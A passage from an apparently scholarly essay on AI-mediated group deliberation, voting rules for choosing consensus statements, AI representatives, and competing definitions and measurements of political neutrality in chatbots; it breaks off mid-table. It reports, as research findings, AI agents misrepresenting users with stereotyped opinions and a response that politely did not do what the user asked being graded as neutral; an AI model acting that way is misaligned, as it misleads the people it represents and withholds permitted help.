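Public bodies have begun to use such tools. Finland's Parliament co-operated in the experiment, which covered four proposals that citizens had submitted to it, and the organisers hoped the results would help MPs review them. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants up to the end of 2025, including one on AI regulation in 2024, whose results Taiwan's digital ministry published, and one in Brazil on AI in public legal aid. In July 2025 Washington, D.C. introduced a different platform, Deliberation.io,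 into city proceedings, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). In this open-source system by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, a chatbot asks each user about their views. None of these governments let the AI make decisions, and launching a tool does not show that it improved them.

### AI representatives

All these systems require people to take part themselves. An AI representative instead takes part on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can have one.

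The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. Discussions can continue indefinitely, so the site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next check the discussion. Users can edit anything their agents have written, and a weekly email points out the action most likely to have misrepresented them. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

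The agents wrote similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion. The average was 0.649 when agents had interviewed their users on the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Neither longer notes nor letting people bring agents from outside the site made the opinions more varied. Low and colleagues suspect that the underlying models fill gaps in the information about users with default views. For example, if an agent has information that its user runs a café but has never asked her about the minimum wage, it may well write a stereotypical café owner's opinion, even if she is an exception.

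A user whose agent misstated her opinion could correct it, but probably would not. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may never have looked. If nobody has read an agreement the agents reached, no person has accepted it, so it is not mediation.

Models may also agree with each other too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found this when groups of models worked through a task that human groups had already discussed.

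The statements that won on Habermolt tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The live system's statements were rated the most representative, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement becomes less representative as it becomes more practical. That is plausible, since naming a deadline or a sum of money gives people something to oppose, but their evidence is shaky. Against a plain summary, the specific statements won 26% of comparisons with one judge and 87% with the other. The test covered only ten discussions, and no users judged the statements.

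Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study from November, ran into the same easy agreement. When agents for invented people drafted rules on AI in 1,000 simulated discussions, they agreed at the earliest possible moment. The researchers therefore switched to a task in which agreement has a price, dividing a budget among four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one that he or she wanted:

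similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences).

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write at length, be less cooperative or demand exact figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude. AI representatives could spare shy people the unequal debate that Sanders described on juries, but in these simulations the advantage went to people who wrote pushier instructions or had a better model. The Habermas Machine offers some protection because its voting rule counts every member's predicted ranking equally, whereas in this study another AI just read the discussion and wrote the budget.

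The researchers then recruited 746 Americans to try three arrangements. On a ten-point scale, they gave an average of 7.6 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to telling a single AI what they wanted and letting it decide. Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. On the study's other two measures of satisfaction, the share was about 58% and 40%, based on the effect sizes.

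Participants who joined the discussion themselves talked with four AI agents. They changed their minds slightly more when they joined in than when an agent took their place, moving 15.4% of their budget on average compared with 13.9%. When asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split.

Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more enthusiastic about being represented. This could become a problem if such systems spread. A café owner who wants a lower minimum wage does best with a stubborn agent, as does a cleaner who wants a higher one. If both choose stubborn agents, neither gains an advantage, and the agents have less reason to look for a phased rise that both people might have accepted.

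## Whether an agreement written by AI belongs to the group

People who endorse a statement an AI wrote for their group can mean different things by their endorsement. One member may agree with every word, another may disagree but think it sums up the discussion fairly, and a third may only dislike it less than the alternatives. When Tessler and colleagues asked participants which text best expressed their current view, they picked the Habermas Machine's final statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. Many people evidently recognised their views in a text they had not written. But such statements express a group's common judgement poorly if they regularly leave out the same minority, and whether they do depends partly on the voting rule.

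### How the Schulze method can override a minority

The Habermas Machine picks its statements with the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats every other head to head always wins, even if it wins each comparison by only one vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rule so favourable to majorities may be the wrong one for finding common ground.

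They imagine an LLM that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Suppose all 100 members of the group regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, but 51 slightly prefer the insult. The insult then beats every neutral statement 51 to 49 and becomes the group's statement, however strongly the other 49 members object. The method's safeguard against splitting the vote between near-copies does harm here, because it makes the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

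Members of a real group could criticise the insult. In the experiments, the revised statements also gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Chooi and colleagues reply that this result holds only on average, and the rule guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group.

### The proportional veto core

Their remedy is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets coalitions of voters rule out the statements they like least, and larger coalitions can rule out more. Out of *n* voters, a coalition *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer to it a set of alternatives whose share of all the statements exceeds

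1 − |*T*| / *n*,

where |*T*| is the number of people in the coalition. The core consists of the statements that no coalition blocks.

Suppose ten residents are choosing among ten statements on the minimum wage, and three of them own cafés. Because the three make up 30% of the group, they can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements, or at least eight, to it. Suppose they all rank "raise it now and ignore employers who complain" ninth and "double it" last. All three prefer the same eight statements to either of these, so they can block both. Under the Schulze method, the other seven residents could impose either one.

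The café owners have to agree with each other to block a statement, though. If one of them moved "raise it now and ignore employers who complain" up to eighth, she would prefer only seven statements to it, too few for the three to block it together. The other two could not block it without her, because they would need nine statements that they both prefer and have only eight. A single resident would have to prefer all ten statements to the one being blocked, which is impossible because it is one of the ten, so nobody has a personal veto. The seven residents who do not own cafés need only four statements that they all prefer, so they can block a proposal to abolish the minimum wage much more easily.

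Any two of the 49 objectors could block the insult. To do so, they must prefer more than 98% of the statements to it, and they prefer 99%.

Residents can find a statement in the core by taking turns, in random order, to strike out whichever remaining statement they like least, until only one is left. This protects a minority from the statements it finds worst, but it does not give the minority's own view a place in the text. A bland statement that nobody ranks near the bottom will survive easily. Chooi and colleagues accept that many statements may survive, and suggest choosing among them by Borda count, which awards each statement points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

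### Tests on simulated voters

In the simulations by Chooi and colleagues, an LLM played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements before picking a winner. The researchers then measured how far they would have to raise the threshold for blocking before no coalition among all 100 people could block that winner. A score of 0 means that the threshold would not have to rise at all. These are the average scores on two of the six topics:

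| Way of choosing | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

On abortion, the Schulze method scored more than ten times as high as the veto-based rule. Its score was still low, since raising the threshold by about one percentage point would on average have removed every valid objection. The simulations therefore give little evidence that the Schulze method usually overrides minorities, although it could in a particular case. The simulations used one model for all the voters, and real people may disagree in less orderly ways, but the voting rules ranked in the same order on real-world preference data.

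They also had an LLM read the 20 statements and write its own version of the common ground, without a vote. It did well with the mixed population, scoring 0.0055 on abortion. With simulated conservatives it scored 0.2313, worse than picking a statement at random (0.1751), while the veto-based rule scored 0.0013. On healthcare the LLM did beat the random choice. The researchers had expected it to do poorly with one-sided groups, because companies train their models to suit the general public. For a group of conservatives discussing abortion, the middle ground an LLM writes may be a position that few of them hold.

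### The choice of statements

The veto's guarantee depends on which statements the AI generates. If the LLM in the earlier example wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, the 49 objectors could not block any of the insults. To block one, they would all have to prefer more than 51% of the statements to it, but they would share a preference only for the neutral statement, which is 1% of the total. The majority, however, could block the neutral statement.

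Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of the statements must itself be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model that has not gone through post-training, because it may be more moderate. This is doubtful, since Ceron and colleagues found that models' political leanings are mostly in place before post-training. Chooi and colleagues also suggest drawing voters at random and having the LLM write a statement from each one's perspective, as they did in the simulations. The statements then reflect the mix of voters, provided the LLM does not turn the café owner into a stereotype.

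Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, accept that the choice of candidate statements matters. In their later paper, they say that the statements should ideally reflect majority and minority views in proportion, but that their system did nothing to ensure this beyond removing exact duplicates. They add that the voting rule is a separate part, which others could replace with one that gives minorities more say.

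The general proof by Chooi and colleagues requires about 10,800 statements to be 95% sure of finding one with a score of 0.1 or less, whatever the size of the population. This figure is cautious, since 20 statements were enough in the simulations. But nobody could compare thousands of statements, so a model would have to predict what each voter thought of them. The veto would then protect these predicted preferences, which may differ from the voters' actual ones.

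### Minority views in the final text

A fair vote among statements can still produce a text in which some members cannot find their own opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI was changing life. Every model's summaries were less representative of participants who said they held a minority view than of everyone else.

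This is consistent with the extra weight that minorities received in the Habermas Machine's revised statements. Those groups had about five members, who could object to a draft, whereas here the models summarised 1,000 opinions at once. Part of the gap may also be unavoidable, because a short text has little room for a view that 2% of people hold. But the gap is a reason not to assume that results from groups of five will carry over to a town.

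One way around the problem is to choose several statements that together represent a group's opinions in proportion, an approach Low and colleagues draw from work by Sara Fish and colleagues. With 100 residents and five statements, about 20 people who share a view should get one of the five. The café owners and the cleaners would then each have their own statement. Ministers would get a more accurate picture of the town, but not an agreement.

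People may also feel that a view is no longer theirs after an AI has rephrased it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups in which junior members disagreed with senior ones. In one version, a junior member could write privately to an AI agent, which paraphrased the message and posted it to the group alongside its own counterarguments. This hid who had objected, but in interviews the juniors said they felt less ownership of what the agent posted. The researchers also found that this arrangement could make people feel less safe about speaking up. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI only posted its own counterarguments, although senior members often discounted these, and juniors felt worse when the group ignored them.

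These were decisions among colleagues, where everyone knew who ranked above whom. The Habermas Machine's participants were anonymous and had less to fear from disagreeing. Even so, if a cleaner writes an angry paragraph about her rent and the AI turns it into "some members raised concerns about affordability", she may reasonably deny that she said it.

### Who chooses the question

An LLM generated the Habermas Machine's questions from examples that the designers supplied, and the designers then screened them down to about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this lets an AI system and a few researchers set the political agenda. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda.

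The examples influence the resulting questions. Palomo Hernández notes that the examples included whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to increase corporate taxes "further", which may suggest that these taxes have already risen a good deal. He points out that the designers could have included questions about regulating large technology companies. He also doubts that an LLM can put a new issue on the agenda, because it works from what people have found divisive in the past. A community may want to reopen an issue that everyone has long treated as settled.

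The wording of a question can limit which options a group considers. A group asked whether to raise the minimum wage may never discuss having the government top up low wages through the tax system, which would put the cost on taxpayers instead of employers. Even an excellent statement on the minimum wage would not show that the group had considered this alternative.

Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the tool, and that citizens could bring their own. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the designers chose topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important. Human organisers also set agendas. British Columbia's politicians limited their assembly to electoral systems, though voters could punish them for choosing a bad subject.

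AI can also help citizens influence an agenda. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai explained its proposals using a chatbot that answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Wichers reports in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that this helped the party notice a sizeable minority who were sceptical of the tax cuts other parties were promising. But the chatbot's published code included a list of blocked terms, so somebody had decided in advance to limit its responses on some issues.

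### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández mainly criticizes the Habermas Machine for overvaluing agreement. He argues that its design does not allow a discussion to end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. Its design also reflects a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Habermas thinks people should enter a discussion open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but he does not require them to reach agreement. He also thinks that any result, and the procedure that produced it, should remain open to challenge.

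The criticism has some merit because a voting rule picks a winner even if everyone dislikes all the candidate statements. Only the members' ratings of the winning statement, not the fact that it won, can show that the group agrees with it. The ballot in the experiments could have included the option "no joint statement", but it did not.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic and thinks AI can benefit deliberation. But he sees problems with what kind of agreement a consensus-generating system produces, whether it includes people's different moral outlooks, and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together. On this reading, a popular statement could be a failure if people accepted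 it because the system had predicted what they would tolerate.

Wichers goes further and calls the decision to optimise for agreement a political act, because it assumes that the purpose of democracy is agreement. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If he is right, the neighbours in the minimum-wage example have no hidden agreement for a mediator to find, and the purpose of democracy is to let whichever of them loses this year try again later.

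The designers reply that a group can agree in a more modest sense, by endorsing a statement as a fair account of what Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement". For example, ten residents might endorse a statement that they all think employers need a year's notice of any rise, but disagree about whether a rise is worth 50 jobs. A council could then promise the notice immediately and hold a vote on the rest.

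This reply is good in principle but fits the experiments less well. Participants rated a statement by answering whether they personally agreed with it. Someone who thought it described the disagreement perfectly but opposed half of it would not have known how to answer. The system also learned from these ratings and rankings, so it was trained to write statements people agreed with, which is different from describing their disagreements accurately. Designers could ask members separately whether a statement describes the discussion accurately and whether they support it.

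Wichers thinks the problem is deeper than that, because any system that optimises has to favour some values over others. But she would accept AI that maps the lines of conflict without choosing a side, and that system would also need a goal, which is to map them accurately. Her objection therefore seems to be to making consensus the goal rather than to having any goal.

### Writing to a mediator instead of talking

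Palomo Hernández also objects that the Habermas Machine keeps participation private and breaks it into small tasks. People write twice, rank twice and make a final choice between two statements, all alone. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees, or answer that person's reasons. In his view, the system treats their preferences as raw material, when deliberation is partly meant to work out what those preferences should be.

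Sætra, who used his magical decision box to make the case for delegating policy to AI, is surprisingly close to him on this point. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says that people who exchange views only through a machine are not deliberating. Arguments and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, so a mediator that removes this friction may remove much of the benefit. He notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. He thinks that without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether the machine has brought people together or only found wording that hides their differences.

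But human mediators also work in private. In a caucus, they meet each side separately and then propose something both might accept. The designers modelled their system on this practice. A cleaner may speak more frankly about her employer if he is not in the room. The group statement can also pass on other members' reasons, so a participant who changes her mind after reading it may be responding to an argument, although she cannot question the person who made it.

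Tessler and colleagues report that participants surveyed after the sessions felt they had affected the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They add that a decision can affect many people who took no part in the discussion, so the bonds between participants are only part of what matters. A large online process may be worth some loss of warmth if it includes people whom a weekend in Dallas would leave out. This supports using written mediation where people cannot meet, but not replacing meetings that already work. Organisers could also use the system to draft a statement and then bring the group together to argue about it.

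In an article with Alvaro Oleart, Palomo Hernández calls the result "deliberation without citizens". This is an exaggeration for the Habermas Machine, since people write the opinions, criticise the draft and rank the results. It fits Habermolt much better, because AI representatives there can join discussions and write opinions while their users do something else. Low and colleagues built Habermolt because mediators such as the Habermas Machine still take up so much of people's time and attention.

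### Parties, unions and movements

Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more broadly that citizens' assemblies, even when held face to face, invite people as isolated individuals and leave out parties, trade unions and social movements. AI would let organisers invite far more individuals without fixing this. According to Zaghouani's summary, they believe such technological solutions reinforce depoliticisation and cut out the organisations that connect citizens to government.

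In a mediated discussion, a cleaner's paragraph formally counts as much as one from the owner of the company that employs her, but he still sets her hours after the session ends. A union could bargain with him, call a strike or campaign for a candidate, and it would still exist next year if the council ignored the group's statement. A discussion group has none of these powers, whether a person or an AI writes its conclusions.

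Organisations also represent people imperfectly. Many cleaners belong to no union, and party members tend to care more about politics than other voters do. Citizens chosen by lot can raise concerns that organised groups neglect, and Ireland's citizens' assembly did not stop parties and campaigners from fighting a referendum afterwards. The complaint is therefore most convincing where a government uses a group statement instead of negotiating with organisations that could oppose it.

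Team Mirai shows that a party can use AI itself. After hearing from voters who were sceptical of tax cuts, it chose to represent them, and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote. A mediator looking for common ground might have reduced their view to a sentence in a statement most people could accept. Wichers contrasts tools like the party's, which feed into political conflict, with the Habermas Machine, which she thinks replaces it. That is unfair to the machine's designers, who say it belongs inside a larger deliberative process, though they have yet to show what that process would look like.

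### What a redesign could change

Several of these criticisms concern choices that designers could make differently. Zaghouani proposes a system that maps the range of opinions before drafting statements. Every draft must include at least one minority criticism and a line on the remaining conflicts of values. The system also links each clause to the contributions behind it. It checks a link by removing a person's contribution and rewriting the clause to see whether anything changes. Members can challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and those whose side the draft has neglected get extra challenges. People must approve the final text.

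The system would choose among drafts by giving each a score:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

Coverage measures how well a draft reflects the main groups of opinion, diversity does the same for minority groups, and erasure measures how much of the important criticism the draft leaves out. Suppose two drafts on the minimum wage have equal coverage and diversity. The smoother one scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.6 for erasure, while the blunter one scores 0.7 and 0.1. The smoother draft wins only if δ, the weight on erasure, is less than 0.4 times α, the weight on endorsement. Nobody can find the right ratio by measurement, just as the neighbours could not find the right weight for lost pay that way. Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the discussion starts. The design still needs testing,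 and its many parts could tire out the people it is supposed to protect.

Other criticisms apply to any mediator. Someone has to frame the question, decide when to stop and put what others meant into words, and a human chair can do all of this badly. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of his objections also apply to deliberation run by people. People in a human-run assembly also face pressure to agree if they must deliver joint recommendations by a deadline. Deliberative polls avoid this pressure by producing no joint text, and an AI-run event could do the same.

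Scale does make a difference, because one model would have the same habits at every table, while a hundred human mediators would differ in theirs. If the model tended to rewrite anger as "concerns", it would do so across the whole town, and officials reading the statements might conclude that nobody was angry.

People often adopt words that somebody else drafted. Union members vote on motions that an official wrote, and a motion that passes becomes the union's position because members could have amended or rejected it. An AI-written statement can belong to a group in the same way if members can see what happened to their objections, change the wording and refuse to issue anything. The Habermas Machine's critique round gives participants part of this power. But even a statement that all ten residents had rewritten and signed would represent only those ten. The rest of the town would have good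 reason to read it, but would still be entitled to vote on the minimum wage.

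## Whether an AI system can be politically neutral

Members of a discussion group can correct a slanted draft if they notice the slant. A voter who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage, or a minister who reads an AI summary of the evidence, usually has little to compare the text with, so they have to rely on the system being neutral. People use "neutral" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of neutrality

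Suppose the council in the minimum-wage example asks an AI system whether to raise the wage. Good studies predict that 30 of the 1,000 workers would lose their jobs, although many opponents of the rise expect far more. A neutral system could do any of the following.

- Refuse to answer. The system replies that it does not take part in political choices. The council learns nothing, and the wage stays where it is unless somebody acts.
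- Give each side equal space. The system writes a paragraph for the rise and one of the same length against it. The fear of heavy job losses gets as much room as the studies that contradict it.
- Follow the evidence wherever it leads. The system reports the forecast of 30 job losses, at which both neighbours would support the rise. Opponents who relied on a gloomier forecast lose their best argument.
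- Satisfy all sides that it is fair. The designers try several answers on supporters and opponents and use one that both groups rate well. Nobody knows what that answer will say until the ratings are in.

An AI system asked to settle a wage dispute can reasonably be called neutral if it refuses to decide or if it follows the evidence. But refusing helps the opponents of a change by leaving the wage as it is, while following the evidence helps the supporters.

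### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral. Even a moderate view is a political position, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. It is also hard to verify, since nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be sure of its author's intentions. There are technical obstacles too. People with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and because an LLM chooses its words partly by chance, one that is neutral on average can still produce a slanted answer.

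Silence favours one side when a council must either change the wage or leave it, but a chatbot that declines to recommend a candidate leaves its user free to ask elsewhere. A system can also describe the moderate view alongside the others without adopting it, though it must still choose which views to describe and how much to say about each.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways of approximating it. Four apply to single answers. A system can refuse to answer, avoid the question by saying something related, present all reasonable views, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Three more apply to a whole system, which could give the same answer whatever the user's politics, match each user's politics openly, or come with a published description of its leanings. The last applies to the market,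 where models with different leanings could balance one another.

All of these approaches have drawbacks. Refusing to answer treats the sides alike and is easy to understand, but it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view informs people better, but the answers are long and may lend weak claims more credibility than they deserve, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. A market of differing models might work as a range of newspapers does, but it would not help with an arbiter, because a dispute over minimum wage rates, for example, has to end in one set of rates that the country enforces.

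### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long objected to the idea that following the evidence avoids these problems because facts are nonpartisan. Their objection is called the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand more proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

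An AI system faces the same problem when it decides whether to tell the council that a rise is safe, in the sense that it would cost at most 36 jobs, few enough for both neighbours to support it. Let *p* be the probability that this is true. If the system gives a false reassurance, people lose their jobs, a harm of size *L*. If it withholds a true one, low-paid workers may go without a rise that both neighbours would have wanted, a harm of size *M*. The expected harm from saying "safe" is (1 − *p*) × *L*, and from not saying it, *p* × *M*. The system should therefore say it only if

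*p* > *L* / (*L* + *M*).

Suppose an AI system must decide whether to reassure a council that a proposal will not cost jobs. If false reassurance is as bad as wrongly staying silent, the system should reassure the council whenever the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. If false reassurance is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. At a probability of 70%, the system should therefore reassure the council in the first case and stay silent in the second. Using the same threshold for every political claim would not make the system neutral, because any threshold depends on a judgement about how bad each mistake is, and a resident who worries most about lost jobs might disagree with that judgement.

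Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability and let others decide what to do about it. This is good advice for an AI system, since each neighbour could then decide whether 70% is high enough. Rudner had already replied that anyone who reports 70% has accepted that 70% is the right figure. Heather Douglas later added that scientists also make value judgements earlier in their work, for example when they classify an ambiguous result. An AI system likewise has to decide which studies to trust and when to stop searching. Jeffrey's method seems to reduce the value judgement a good deal but not eliminate it. Much of the benefit is lost if the council wants a yes or a no.

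### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, would let people on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that a neutral chatbot may sometimes change people's minds. A model trained never to do so would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody. Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with LLMs made people up to two percentage points more likely to favour Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them. He does not think this shift alone establishes bias, because it also matters whether the models gave people good reasons or left out something important.

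His own proposal is "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the system should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides.

Suppose the designers test three answers about raising the minimum wage. Answer A has the approval of 80% of the people who support the increase and 40% of those who oppose it. Answer B has the approval of 60% of each camp, and answer C has 50% of each. The designers reject C, even though its approval is equal across the camps, because B has higher approval in both. They keep A and B because replacing either with the other would lower approval in one camp. Economists say that such options lie on the Pareto frontier. The designers then choose the option on the frontier with the smallest approval gap between the camps, which is B, since its gap is zero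 and A's is 40 points.

B need not be the most popular answer overall. In a town with 700 supporters and 300 opponents, A would please 680 people and B only 600. Unlike a simple majority vote, the rule protects the smaller camp as much as the larger one. But it can be rigid. If the designers found a fourth answer with 90% approval among supporters and 59% among opponents, they would still have to choose B, which lowers approval among supporters by 30 points to raise it among opponents by one. An alternative rule, choosing the answer with the highest approval in whichever camp likes it less, would also select B.

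The percentages also depend on how people are divided into camps. Suppose 100 of the 300 opponents want to abolish the minimum wage, while the other 200 only think this rise is too large. B could reach 60% approval among opponents if 180 of those 200 approved of it and none of the abolitionists did. If the abolitionists were counted as a third camp, B's approval in that camp would be 0%.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, accept that people may disagree about who counts as a side. They suggest finding the sides from surveys, using the same kind of proportional rule that can pick several statements for a divided group. Somebody still has to choose how many sides the rule allows. If it allows ten, any 100 of the 1,000 residents who share a view get a side, which is just enough for the abolitionists, but if it allows only two, they would need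 500.

Maximum equal approval can also favour a false answer over a true one. If the last rise eliminated hardly any jobs and nearly all the research agrees, an answer that reports this might please 85% of supporters and 35% of opponents. The false statement that "experts disagree" would be favoured if it pleased 60% of both. Stray and colleagues know that approval is not truth, and they designed their study around disputes about values. They also note that factual disputes often involve values, such as which sources people trust. They expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. It seems least likely to work where a whole camp shares a false belief, since the camp would then object to the correction.

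To see whether any answers satisfy both sides, the researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each stated a position on four of 20 issues, such as the minimum wage, and rated an AI answer on each. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The table gives average approval, where 0 means strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response", 0.75 agreement and 1 strong agreement.

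| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that took its side. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, more often than any other kind of answer. This is encouraging, though a score of 0.68 is still slightly below "agree", and on abortion the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that agreed with them. Some participants objected to hearing from the other side at all, including one who wrote of school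 vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Grok had almost no average gap, but it was not balanced on individual issues. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so its leanings partly cancelled out. The small average gap would not help a council that consulted it about only one of these issues.

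### Measurements of political slant

In the largest study of how Americans see LLMs' politics, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 people to compare pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers thought nearly every model's answer leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Westwood and colleagues doubt that readers were simply mistaking unwelcome facts for bias, because the questions mostly concerned trade-offs between values and even Democrats saw the tilt.

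*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that reused questions from that study but did not ask the public. Each model had to answer in 30 words, and a reporter noted whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the *Post* put each question to each model five times and had another model classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit makes it harder to include two sides, but Google's Gemini nearly always did so.

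Anthropic tests whether a model helps equally with opposing political requests. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another for an essay against it. A second model grades whether both got an equally full and willing response. The current version of the test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that two Claude models scored about 95% in the first public round, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but ahead of GPT-5 at 89%. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

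A score of 99% can hide bias on an entire topic. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, or about nine per topic, so a model could fail every pair on the minimum wage, pass all the others and still score 99.3%. The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, the largest difference from the original grades was for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked, so the two graders in effect disagreed about whether avoiding a request counts as neutral.

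OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. A grading model marks an answer down if it presents a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covers only one side, inflames or dismisses the user's view, or refuses without good reason. In October 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed less bias than any of its earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic both write their own tests and train their models towards similar goals. They have also had a commercial reason to score well since July 2025, when the White House demanded ideologically neutral AI from government contractors. Stray and colleagues criticize such tests for being opaque and leaving out human judges. The first criticism is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which has published its prompts and grading method.

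Before the 2026 election, Swedish researchers had six AI models write roughly 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, on 107 issues. They sorted the texts by whether they supported a proposal, opposed it or stayed neutral, then compared the results with the positions of political parties. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

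These tests produced different winners and losers.

| Test | What counts as neutral | Most neutral | Least neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | Readers see no partisan tilt | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
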